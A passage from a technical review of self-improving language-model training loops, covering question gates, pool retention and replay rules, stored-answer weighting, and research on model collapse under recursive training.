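| Both | 2.0 / 1.7 | 49.1 / 51.5 | 990 |

The gate nearly doubled the compute required and achieved little, while cross-fitted scoring helped a great deal. This seems to contradict Pu and colleagues, who found that the gate mattered more than the reward. The results probably differ because the gates do. Their gate runs a program, which gives information that the model lacks. The gate here relies on six answers from the same model, which can all repeat its mistake.

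A test on 3,000 fixed questions supports Chen and colleagues' explanation. With ordinary scoring, false agreement for the 4B model was 5.8 percent. It fell to 5.0 percent when they split the questions at random between the two extra solvers, and to 0.4 percent when they split them by document. An extra solver was not enough if it had trained on other questions from the same document.

Still, a gain of more than eight points on the benchmarks is surprisingly large for a three-to-five-point fall in false agreement. A solver that hasn't trained on a document also finds questions about it harder, which changes the proposer's reward even where every label is correct. Some of the gain may come from that. The method can't remove errors that both solvers learned before the loop began, or errors that several documents share.

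### What a strict gate costs

A strict gate rejects good questions as well as bad ones, so a loop that fills its batches from the pool has to reuse old questions more. Given the earlier counts for Search Self-play, a looser gate that raised the number of new questions per step from 64 to 128 would cut the average number of replays per question from three to one.

The available evidence suggests this is a poor trade. Tan and colleagues saw no significant harm from repeating carefully filtered problems 25 times, while removing the document check from Search Self-play lowered performance by 7.3 points. But Lu and colleagues did not test a slightly looser check, which might lower it much less.

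Pu and colleagues tested slightly looser gates, but the strict gate gave the best held-out accuracy of the seven leak rates. Letting in broken programs also did little to relieve the shortage of new tasks, which came mainly from the difficulty limits described earlier.

They also introduced a 5 percent leak after training had settled, following 150 steps with the strict gate. Accuracy matched that of the strict run until step 400, but was 0.420 against 0.674 at step 450 and 0.481 against 0.686 at step 500. Oddly, the same leak had done almost no harm when it was present from the start. A late leak may be worse, but with one run of each, the drop could also be an instability that another run would not repeat.

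When the gate is less reliable, making it stricter can also worsen results. When Wei and colleagues raised the required lead over the runner-up from 1.6 to 2.0 times, the mathematics average fell from 72.3 to 71.3, and lowering it to 1.2 gave 71.6. They suspect that the strict setting removed too many questions, though they did not count them. Requiring a high vote share also favours questions that the solver already finds easy, so a stricter vote filter can remove harder questions as well as errors.

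Requiring a question to pass most of several checks may be better than loosening the acceptance rule. Suppose the checking model passes 80 percent of good questions and 10 percent of bad ones. Accepting any question that passes at least one of two checks raises those figures to 96 and 19 percent, so nearly twice as many bad questions get in. Requiring two passes out of three gives about 90 and 3 percent, which admits more good questions and fewer bad ones than a single check. This works only if the checks' errors are independent, and a model that has learned a wrong answer will tend to repeat it in all three.

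## Choosing how long a question stays and how often it returns

A retention rule determines when a question that has passed the gate leaves the pool and how often the solver sees it before then. If the program fills every slot, the average number of returns depends only on how many new questions arrive. For example, if new questions fill a quarter of each batch, a question returns three times on average. The rule controls which questions are repeated and when, but it can lower the average only by leaving slots empty.

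### Rules based on age

Keeping every question needs no settings and preserves the widest range of questions. But as the solver improves, questions that suited it when it was weak become too easy and take up training without helping it learn. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) call this temporal value decay in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*. The earliest questions are also repeated the most.

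Emptying the pool at intervals deals with both problems, and in Search Self-play, emptying it every 10 steps beat unlimited reuse. But questions written just after a reset come back far more often than those written just before the next reset, because the pool then has only a few questions to fill all the spare slots.

Dropping the oldest questions first avoids this. The earlier illustrative loop has 64 new questions per step and 192 slots to fill. If the pool holds the last ten steps' questions, it has 640 entries, and the program draws each one 0.3 times per step on average for ten steps. After the first few steps of the run, every question therefore gets about three replays, and none is older than it could be with resets. This sliding window is better in theory, but Lu and colleagues did not test one.

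The pool should have a limit on the age of its questions rather than on their number. Pu and colleagues limited their pool to 16,384 tasks. Late in training, they added about one new task per step, so a full pool would take more than 16,000 steps to turn over. A size limit therefore removes old questions too slowly when the proposer slows down, which is when they do the most harm. An age limit, however, empties the pool if the proposer fails. Both limits also delete rare kinds of question along with stale ones.

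Programs that learn board games by playing against themselves faced this choice earlier. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, trained on positions from its latest 500,000 games. David Wu's Go program KataGo, which he described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), uses a window that grows more slowly than the total:

W = c × (1 + β × ((N/c)^α − 1) / α)

N is the number of positions generated so far, c is 250,000, α is 0.75 and β is 0.4. At 250,000 positions, the window includes all of them. At 2.5 million it includes about 870,000, or 35 percent, and at 250 million about 24 million, or just under 10 percent. Play improves so fast early in training that the data is soon out of date. Later it changes slowly, so older games stay useful for longer.

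By the same reasoning, a self-improving loop could start with a short window and lengthen it as the proposer's questions stabilize. The comparison is loose because KataGo's old moves and results come from weaker versions of the program and include outdated answers, while a stored question with a correct reference answer only becomes too easy.

### Prompt Replay: a cap, a wait and a preferred difficulty

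In Baroian and Berger's Prompt Replay, each training step uses 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. The program then stores every question with a pass rate between 0.25 and 0.75 (4 to 12 correct attempts). A stored question must wait 10 steps before it can return. The program fills up to 24 of the 32 slots with the eligible questions whose pass rates are closest to 0.5, and takes the rest from an ordinary dataset. Each time a question returns, the program measures its pass rate again and removes the question if the rate has left the range or the question has returned 15 times.

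The preference for 0.5 follows from the size of the update. Suppose a share p of the attempts succeeds. Without division by the standard deviation, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − p and each wrong one −p, so the mean squared advantage is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p)

The update multiplies each attempt's gradient by its advantage. If the size of those gradients doesn't depend on whether the attempt succeeded, the squared size of the update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. For a small learning rate, the expected gain in reward is roughly the learning rate times that squared size. The gain is therefore largest at a pass rate of 0.5, and is still three quarters of the maximum at 0.25 and 0.75. Fatemi (2026) derives the same p(1 − p) score in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* and uses it to rank a whole dataset.

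One weakness of the argument is that a large update may not be useful. The faulty question about the Temptations has several right answers but only one stored answer, so its pass rate might be near 0.5 however well the solver searches. This rule would then give the question top priority until the solver memorised the stored name. Baroian and Berger and Fatemi all used existing datasets with reference answers, where such questions should be less common. In a pool that the model wrote itself, the cap on reuses is the main protection against them.

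The derivation also fails for the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. That division makes the mean squared advantage 1 for every group with mixed results, whatever its pass rate. The pass rate then affects only the risk that all attempts in a group get the same result. With 16 attempts, that risk is 1 percent at a pass rate of 0.25 and 19 percent at 0.9. Very easy and very hard questions are still worth avoiding, but there is little reason to prefer a pass rate of 0.5 to 0.25.

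Baroian and Berger tested the method in three runs, one with Llama-3.2-3B and two with Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose faster at first than in ordinary training, partly because the solver wasted less time on questions it never solved. At one point the Llama run had completed 150 steps in the time ordinary training took to complete 50. One Qwen run completed about 30 percent more steps than its baseline. The other gained almost nothing, because it had twice as many processors for generating answers, so generation was no longer the bottleneck.

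All three runs then levelled off early. In two of them, Baroian and Berger trained the baseline for longer, and it levelled off about two points higher. They suspect they reused questions too often or too many times. They tried other settings only in small experiments and left a full search to future work. If stored questions fill 24 of the 32 slots, as in the illustrative Search Self-play loop, each new question comes back three times on average. Only questions in the preferred range return, so if half of the new questions qualify, those come back about six times each. Tan and colleagues saw no significant harm from 25 repeats.

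Loss of variety is at least as likely a cause of the gap. With only eight new questions per step, the solver gets a quarter as many different questions as in ordinary training. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since there was only one run per setting and Baroian and Berger cite an estimate that the error between runs can be up to 2 percent. They also found a technical fault in the Llama run, where a step took 20 minutes instead of the usual one or two.

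There is even less evidence for the waiting period. Waits of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps gave similar results, but this was on the Qwen2.5-Math model. Baroian and Berger consider their tests on that model invalid because it did as well with 32 endlessly repeated questions. Waiting is still sensible because training on other questions changes the solver in the meantime, so a correct answer after a wait is better evidence of skill than one given a step after the last practice.

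If each question must wait ten steps between uses, supplying 192 stored questions per step requires a pool of at least 192 × 11 = 2,112 questions. At 64 new questions per step, collecting that many takes 33 steps. A loop that combined this wait with a reset every 10 steps would never reuse a question.

A cap on reuses limits the damage from any one question, including a faulty one, but it can leave too few questions to fill the batch. With 64 new questions per step and a cap of two reuses, stored questions can fill at most 128 slots, which leaves 64 of the 256 empty. A partly empty batch may still be better than repeating the same few questions more often than the cap allows.

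### Keeping difficulty labels up to date

Any rule based on difficulty needs a recent pass rate, which the program gets only when the solver attempts the question. *Prompt Replay* takes pass rates from the solver's training attempts, so a question waiting in the pool keeps the pass rate from the solver's last attempts at it. The pass rates closest to 0.5 may then be the ones that most need correcting.

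OPT-Zero, the training loop for optimisation problems in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, stores up to 512 problems for reuse. Its solver attempts each valid new problem eight times, and the program discards the problem if none or all of the attempts succeed. The rest enter the store. In each of 15 rounds, the solver trains on 64 problems, of which 80 percent are new and 20 percent come from the store. The target mix for each group is 50 percent hard (a pass rate of 0.25 or less), 30 percent medium and 20 percent easy. When the store is full, the program removes easy problems first. It also limits how many problems may share the same structure, such as the same number of variables and constraints.

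After each round, the program updates the difficulty labels of only the stored problems the solver has just attempted, about 13 per round. In a full store of 512, most labels would date from many rounds earlier. A problem labeled hard in the third round could keep that label long after the solver had mastered it, and the rule that removes easy problems first would keep it in the store.

Removing the store lowered average accuracy over six benchmarks from 81.6 to 72.9. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered it less, to 75.1. Removing the store also took stored problems out of the proposer's prompts, where they serve as examples of what not to repeat, so the loss doesn't measure the effect of replay alone. Most of it seems more likely to have come from the proposer writing less varied problems, since the solver would have drawn only about 190 stored problems in the whole run. The paper also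 compares weightings of easy, medium and hard problems, and favouring hard ones worked best. It does not test the 80/20 split or the label updates separately.

Fatemi's method moves questions that the solver always solves into one pool and those it never solves into another. Every ten steps it retests one question from the first pool and three from the second, and returns any with mixed results to normal training. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 mathematics problems, the method was ahead of random sampling at almost every check over 250 steps. Fatemi presents it as a proof of concept and warns that choosing questions that produce larger updates has an effect similar to raising the learning rate. Part of the faster progress may therefore come from the size of the updates.

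Retesting unsolved questions could keep many useful ones from being discarded. In OPT-Zero, the solver failed all eight attempts at about 56 percent of the valid problems, and the program threw them away, although a later solver might have solved some of them. Retesting is riskier where no program can check the answers. If the solver suddenly matches the stored answer to a question it has always failed, it may have improved, or it may have learned the proposer's mistake, as happened in Dr. Zero.

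### Why some mastered questions should come back

A question the solver always gets right produces no update, which is a good reason to remove it. But training on other questions still changes the solver, and nothing in the reward prevents it from forgetting how to solve the removed ones. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a fixed set of questions about images. After about 100 steps of ordinary GRPO, validation accuracy stopped rising, while the number of questions the model had once solved but now got wrong kept growing.

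ReMind puts a quarter of newly mastered questions into a queue. Every fifth step, questions from the front of the queue replace 10 percent of the batch, so reviews take up about 2 percent of training. A reviewed question leaves the queue if the solver again gets it right every time. Otherwise, it goes to the back.

Of 1,275 reviews, 269 (about 21 percent) had mixed results. Qin and colleagues read this as partial forgetting, but chance could produce the same figure. They normally used eight attempts per question and counted a question as mastered if all eight were correct. A question with a true pass rate of 0.97 has a 78 percent chance of meeting that standard. On a second test, it has a 22 percent chance of at least one mistake, even if the model hasn't changed.

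In a second experiment that controls for this, Qin and colleagues started from one saved model and reviewed the same mastered questions either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below that of the model with immediate reviews. Practice on these questions helped the model retain them, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also helped with other questions of the same kind.

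The effect on test accuracy was surprisingly large. Qin and colleagues compared ReMind with methods that store the model's old answers, using Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and eight benchmarks:

| Method | What returns | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nothing | 60.25 |
| ExGRPO | Old answers, chosen by the question's pass rate and the model's certainty | 61.16 |
| RLEP | Old answers that a checker had marked correct | 61.48 |
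| RePO | Old answers | 62.02 |
| ReMind | Mastered questions, with new answers | 64.06 |

With 256 questions per step, 2 percent is about five reviews, and if a fifth of them have mixed results, only about one review per step changes the model. That seems too few to add 3.8 points, so some of the gain may be variation between runs. But ReMind also improved two stronger training methods, by 3.4 and 1.5 points, and review shares from 1 to 10 percent all beat plain GRPO. Raising the share above 2 percent brought no further gain, so protecting against forgetting seems to require only a small part of the batch.

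*Prompt Replay*'s waiting period does not really conflict with this result, because it applies to questions that the solver is still learning. Yu, Mou and colleagues propose reassessing the pool regularly and retiring mastered items, which is also compatible with the result if a few of those items can return. They have not tested the proposal, and they would judge mastery by the model's own certainty. Without reference answers, this criterion would also retire questions on which the solver is consistently wrong.

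Forgetting is most severe when the tasks change completely. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1000. The forgetting disappeared when the training data for each new task included text that the model had generated earlier. This was supervised training of a tiny model, but a proposer that moves from one topic to the next could cause similar forgetting in a solver.

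Old questions also keep the solver from adapting only to the latest proposer. In game-playing systems, a player that trains only against its current self can forget how to beat earlier strategies. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 in 2018, therefore played 80 percent of its games against its current version and 20 percent against past ones, the same split as OPT-Zero's. A proposer rewarded with 1 − p has some incentive to return to topics the solver has forgotten, because the reward for them is high again. But a proposer that has settled on a few templates may no longer be able to write questions on those topics, in which case only the pool can supply them.

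### Storing answers as well as questions

Generating attempts often takes more resources than any other part of training, particularly for search agents, which is a reason to store attempts as well as questions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that most training of language models still uses fresh attempts and discards them after a few updates. Stored attempts come from an older policy, which causes two problems that stored questions don't have.

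One problem with reusing a stored answer is that its advantage is out of date. Suppose the solver answered a question correctly when its pass rate on that question was 0.2, which gave the answer an advantage of 0.8. If the pass rate is now 0.9, a new correct answer would get an advantage of 0.1, so the stored answer has eight times the weight it should have in the update.

The other is that the current solver might rarely write such an answer. The standard correction is the probability ratio described earlier, w = π_new/π_old, which serves as an importance weight for each stored answer. This makes the average correct, but as the policies move apart a few answers get huge weights and the rest almost none. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of fresh answers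 that would give an equally precise estimate:

n_eff = n / (1 + Var(w)) ≤ n × exp(−D)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It adds up over the tokens in an answer, so an average of 0.003 per token gives a D of 3 for a 1,000-token answer. At that divergence, 100 stored answers are worth at most five fresh ones.

Clipping is the usual alternative. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) clip the ratio for each token to between 0.8 and 1.28, and acknowledge that this limits the error without removing it. They also delete every answer after a fixed number of steps, prefer answers with large advantages, and add stored answers to a full set of fresh ones instead of replacing any. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics tests, from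 one run per setting. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of 8 or 16 attempts is correct.

| Oldest answer allowed | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No stored answers | 15.75 | 27.64 |
| 1 step | 16.49 | 29.59 |
| 10 steps | 16.58 | 32.35 |
| 60 steps | 15.28 | 26.66 |

Training with a limit of 60 steps did worse than training with no stored answers, even though clipping affected under 1 percent of the ratios. A low clipping rate therefore does not guarantee that stored answers are still fit to use.

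In the main comparison, with three runs per setting, the method with a 10-step limit scored 0.6 points higher than plain GRPO at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. It scored 1.7 points higher at 4 billion, but results at that size varied by more than 1.7 points between runs. A single run at 8 billion parameters showed no gain. Simpler forms of replay, which mixed fresh and stored answers in one pool, did worse than plain GRPO at 4 billion parameters even with the same age limit.

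Ma and colleagues gradually lower the priority of old answers instead of deleting them at a fixed age. An answer's priority is the size of its reward multiplied by exp(−age/τ), with τ usually 500 steps. On a search task similar to the one in Search Self-play, the best success rate during training was 51 percent without replay, 34 percent with replay that ignored age, and 74 percent with replay that lowered priority with age. Both forms of replay made extra updates with stored answers, so the difference between them comes from how they treat age.

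At these settings, the chance of drawing an answer halves only after about 580 steps, far longer than Yoo and colleagues' limit of ten. The two studies differ in tasks, algorithms and priorities, and even within Ma and colleagues' tests the best τ was 500 for one puzzle and 1,000 for another. Each loop that stores answers therefore needs its own limit, preferably set by measuring how far the policy has moved. Where generating new answers is practical, storing only the questions avoids the problem.

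### Restarting the solver instead of the pool

A reset removes old questions but leaves whatever the solver has memorised from them. Earlier methods kept the questions and reset the model instead. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write reasoning for questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and fine-tuned on it. Each round restarted from the original weights to avoid overfitting. ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues described in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), also restarted from the original weights, to keep the model from drifting too far from them. Even so, on programming problems most of its gain came in the first round, and further rounds made results worse.

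*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin et al., 2022) showed a related problem in agents that learn games and robot control. Agents that train heavily on their first experiences can learn less from later ones. Periodically resetting the last layers of the network, while keeping all the stored data, restored learning. Later work used such resets to train many more times on each piece of data. Ma and colleagues cite LoRR, a 2025 method that brings the idea to language models.

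Restarts suit methods that alternate between generating a dataset and fine-tuning on it, since each round trains from scratch on the best data so far. In a loop that updates the solver at every step, a full restart would discard hundreds of steps of training, and the proposer's questions would suddenly be too hard. Many of these loops already use a milder version of the same idea, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Restarts also don't fix wrong reference answers, because the solver learns them again from the same pool.

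### A worked choice when a quarter of proposals are valid

Suppose a loop like Search Self-play proposes 256 questions per step, 64 of them pass the gate, and the solver attempts each question five times. The figures below are illustrative, and no one has tested this combination of rules.

Instead of filling 256 slots at any cost, it makes sense to choose the number of repeats first and let the batch size follow. The gate in such a loop lets some faulty questions through, so the 25 repeats that carefully filtered problems tolerated are too many. A cap of four stays close to the average of three that the earlier estimate gave for the successful run with resets. The other settings are:

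- All 64 new questions train the solver and the proposer. Stored questions train only the solver.
- A question enters the pool if one to four of its five attempts succeed. If 60 percent qualify, that is about 38 per step.
- A question stays for ten steps, as a sliding window, and can return every second step at most.
- It leaves early if all five attempts get the same reward.
- A quarter of the questions that the solver always gets right go into a review queue. Every fifth step, about 20 of them return.

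If each return has a 15 percent chance of producing a uniform group, a question comes back on average

1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ ≈ 3.2 times

Stored questions then fill about 38 × 3.2 ≈ 122 slots. Adding 64 new questions and an average of four reviews brings the total to 190, so a batch of 192 would be about right. That needs a quarter fewer attempts than a batch of 256.

Five correct answers in five attempts are weak evidence that the model has mastered a question, since a question with a true pass rate of 0.8 produces that result about a third of the time. The review queue catches some of the questions wrongly judged to be mastered, and more attempts per question would make these errors less common.

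Early in training, perhaps only five proposals per step are valid, and these rules would supply about 15 questions. Raising the cap would fill the batch with questions from an untrained proposer. It is safer to collect questions over several steps before each solver update and start the ten-step limit when a question is first used. Later, if 128 proposals per step are valid, a batch of 192 has room for only about 60 stored questions, so the average number of returns per question falls below one without any change to the rules.

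The window length is the first setting to vary, because no experiment so far has compared 10 steps with 20 or 40. A gate that checks answers by running code would justify keeping questions longer and raising the cap on returns. If the reference answers are majority votes, returning each question once is probably enough.

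## Deciding whether outside data is needed: what research on model collapse shows

The retention rules above discard most questions within about ten steps, but research on model collapse seems to favor keeping old data. Generative models trained repeatedly on model output usually maintain their quality if all earlier data stays in the training set, but deteriorate if they train only on the newest output. Whether this finding applies to a self-improving loop affects how much old material to keep and whether the loop needs data that the model did not write.

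### How a chain of models loses information

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes collapse mainly to finite samples. Each model learns from a limited sample of its predecessor's output, which can miss rare cases. If 0.5 percent of documents concern a particular topic, a random sample of 100 documents has a 61 percent chance of including none of them. A model that copies the frequencies in such a sample gives the topic zero probability, so no later generation can bring it back. If every model copies its sample's frequencies, the chain eventually produces only one kind of document.

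A Gaussian, or bell curve, shows how the losses compound. Draw 100 values from it, estimate the mean and variance, draw 100 new values from the fitted curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because the sample mean fits these values better than the true mean does, the estimate is on average too low by a factor of (n − 1)/n. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, derive this familiar bias as the first step of their analysis. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance after t generations is

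E[σₜ²] = 0.99ᵗ × σ²

The average variance shrinks by 1 percent a generation, to about 37 percent of the original after 100 generations. Most chains end up with less, because a few chains with high variance pull up the average. The median chain retains only about 13 percent. The typical error in the fitted mean also grows, from 0.1 to about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, so the final curve is usually too narrow and in the wrong place.

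Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate but does not prevent collapse, since Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1 but typically differs from 1 by about 14 percent. A 14 percent rise followed by a 14 percent fall leaves 98 percent of the original variance, so these fluctuations tend to shrink it over many generations.

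They also tested a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuning each generation on text from the one before. When later generations trained on none of the original text, their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, the increase was minor. Those runs also trained for ten passes instead of five, which may explain part of the difference.

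### Replacing data and accumulating it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of building the next training set. One replaces the old data with the newest synthetic data, and the other accumulates data, keeping the original data and everything generated since.

Their proof concerns linear regression. Each of T data points has d input features x and a label y = x·w* + noise, where w* is the true set of weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates w* by least squares. It then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus new noise, and the next model learns from those labels. After n generations, the expected test error is

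Replace: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Accumulate: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set at the time it is added. Its noise therefore moves the estimate 1/i as far as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

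Accumulation also makes the training set larger, which might explain the benefit by itself. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a model that discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each time, to match the accumulated one. Its error grows with the logarithm of n, much more slowly than under plain replacement but still without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's:

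| Generations | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

The exact formulas hold only with at least d + 2 data points per generation, independent input features of equal variance, the same number of new points and the same noise level in each generation, and no regularisation. The original labels must also stay in the training set. Because only the labels are synthetic, the setting is closer to a loop that generates pseudo-labels for existing questions than to one that generates its own questions.

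Experiments with neural networks mostly show the same pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test loss rose when newly generated data replaced the old data, and stayed level or fell when it was added to the old data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the original data need not come from people, as long as it comes from outside the chain of models being trained. But in image models trained on faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

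Limiting the damage does not necessarily improve the model. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, prove for a broad class of losses that training on synthetic data with no new information about the target cannot beat the best use of the original data. In their test on film plots, a small language model whose output was added to its training data neither improved nor deteriorated much over ten rounds, while one trained only on growing synthetic sets collapsed.

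### How much new real data is enough

Turgeman and Tirer worked out how little new real data an accumulating model can manage with. Their model fits a Gaussian to everything collected so far. Each new batch mixes real samples with the model's own, and the model can't tell them apart. Its estimates approach the truth if and only if

Σ (real share of batch t) × (batch t's share of the whole pool) = ∞

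If all batches are the same size, batch t makes up about 1/t of the pool. A constant real share of even 1 percent then satisfies the criterion, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A real share that falls like 1/ln t also satisfies it. A share that falls like 1/√t or 1/t fails the criterion because synthetic samples accumulate too quickly, even though the total number of real samples still grows without limit. The error still stays bounded, and even with no new real data, the mean's expected squared error never exceeds twice its initial value.

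Meeting the criterion can still be useless in practice, because convergence may be extremely slow:

| Synthetic share of each batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the mean's squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image model on mixed batches. The model improved on its starting quality when, and only when, the batches included new real images. But when the synthetic share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory does not predict.

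Keeping old data can even hurt. Bakshi and Chakraborty studied batches that grow like t² while their real share falls like 1/t. A model trained only on the newest batch approaches the truth, but in their simulations a model that accumulated all the batches did not. Accumulation also fails under Turgeman and Tirer's criterion, because each batch makes up about 3/t of the pool, so its real data makes up about 3/t², and the sum of 3/t² is finite. The early batches contain the errors of early models, which an accumulating model keeps averaging in. Of all the results on collapse, this one comes closest to explaining why emptying a pool can help.

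### When image models start copying

The closest link between collapse and memorisation comes from Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*. They worked with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each generation trained from scratch on the previous generation's images. The generalisation score measures how far the new images are from copies:

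score = average, over all generated images, of the distance to the nearest training image

A model that only copies its training images gets a score close to zero. When training started with 32,768 real photographs, the first models produced new images, but after several generations they could only reproduce their training images. The score fell almost exponentially, and it fell faster with smaller training sets. With only 1,024 images, the model was already copying in the first generation.

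The number of images stayed the same within each chain, so a shrinking dataset cannot explain the change. Shi and colleagues point to falling entropy, which they estimate from the distance between each training image and its nearest neighbour. The images became tightly clustered, although their overall variance barely fell. Across generations and dataset sizes, the entropy of the training set correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the generalisation score.

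That figure probably overstates how well entropy predicts copying. Both measures use nearest-neighbour distances, and when training images are tightly clustered, a new image from the same cluster is close to one of them even if it isn't a copy. The side-by-side images are better evidence that copying occurred. Repetition must have contributed to the copying too, since each model made 500 passes over its training set in the main experiments.

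Shi and colleagues also tested a form of accumulation in which each model trains on a fixed number of images drawn from all the real and synthetic images accumulated so far. The generalisation score still fell. They ran fewer than ten generations, so they could not tell whether it would level off or continue towards zero.

Their remedy is to choose training images that are far apart. The program starts with a random image and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. In one accumulating chain, this improved the eighth generation's Fréchet Inception Distance, an image-quality measure where lower is better, from 75.7 to 44.7. Part of the gain probably came from selecting more real images. On a dataset of faces, they made up 65 percent of the eighth training set, compared with 12.5 percent under random selection.

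But selection also helped when every candidate was synthetic. Training on the most spread-out 80 percent of the generated images gave a distance of 38.2, compared with 49.5 when training on all of them. Keeping only 20 percent gave 56.0, presumably because too few images remained.

A loop could choose questions from its pool in the same way, using a model that turns text into vectors to measure how similar the questions are. It should first use a reliable gate to remove faulty questions, because the method favours unusual items and faulty questions are often unusual.

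### What happens to larger language models

Much of the evidence on collapse comes from small models. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, used OLMo-2, an open family of language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens of text and then continued its pre-training on that text alone. The table shows the runs in which the model wrote without any prompt, with average scores on six benchmarks:

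| | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| Round 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| Round 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| Round 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

These figures show perplexity improving for the 13B model in the first round, although Nakamura and colleagues conclude that it never improved. The improvement means little, because perplexity gets slightly worse in the paper's second set of figures for the same two models. Scores fell in every setting, though only by one or two points after three rounds.

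Training on a billion tokens of real text raised the 7B model's score to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3, so the training procedure itself did not cause the drop in scores. Filtering the synthetic text by perplexity did not raise the 7B model's score above its starting value. Unlike in the image experiments, more varied text did not consistently lead to better scores. When each passage started with 64 tokens of real text, the 7B model's score fell by 0.9 points instead of 1.3, but the 13B model's score was no different.

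Nakamura and colleagues infer that successful self-improvement depends on outside knowledge that people build into the process. This inference fits their results, but they did not test a loop that included such knowledge.

Adding new human text may not be enough if the model keeps rewriting the old text. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) added human text at every stage but had the latest model regenerate the text from all earlier stages. They saw collapse reliably only when they ran at least six stages. Their remedy is to ignore the loss on any token the model already predicts with high confidence. They report that models could then train on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. Group-relative training already does something similar with questions the solver has mastered.

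### Whether accumulation prevents collapse or delays it

Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) compared image models trained only on the latest output, models that also kept a fixed set of real images, and models that received new real images each round, according to *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026). They concluded that any loop without new real data eventually collapses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues object that nearly all of those experiments used only the newest synthetic data rather than accumulating it.

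Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) show in *Strong Model Collapse* that, in their regression setting, replacing as little as 1 percent of the training data with synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds a similar floor on error when a model trains on a mixture of real and synthetic data, but also proves that a two-stage procedure avoids it, so the floor depends partly on how training combines the data. By contrast, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that error will probably stay bounded if data accumulate, even as the share of human data approaches zero.

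Much of this is a disagreement about what counts as collapse. In the regression example, accumulating data leaves the error at up to 1.64 times that of the first model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say this avoids collapse because the error has a limit, but someone who requires later models to be at least as good as the first would call the same result a failure.

The rest of the dispute is about neural networks, which the proofs do not cover. Accumulation clearly slows the damage over a few generations. But the face models were still getting worse when the experiment ended, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small image dataset deteriorated quickly despite accumulation. It remains unclear whether accumulation stops the decline in neural networks.

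### Why a growing question pool is a different case

In Search Self-play, a pool that grew throughout the run did worse than one emptied every ten steps. This seems to contradict the results on accumulation, but the two settings differ in several ways:

| | Accumulation in collapse research | Question pool in a self-improving loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the training data keeps | Real data and model output | Mostly questions the proposer wrote |
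| What the model learns | To reproduce a distribution | To answer questions correctly |
| How training handles errors | Usually treats every sample as true | A gate removes some, and a program or document may supply the answer |
| What counts as failure | Moving away from the real data | Gaining less skill on new questions than the model could have |

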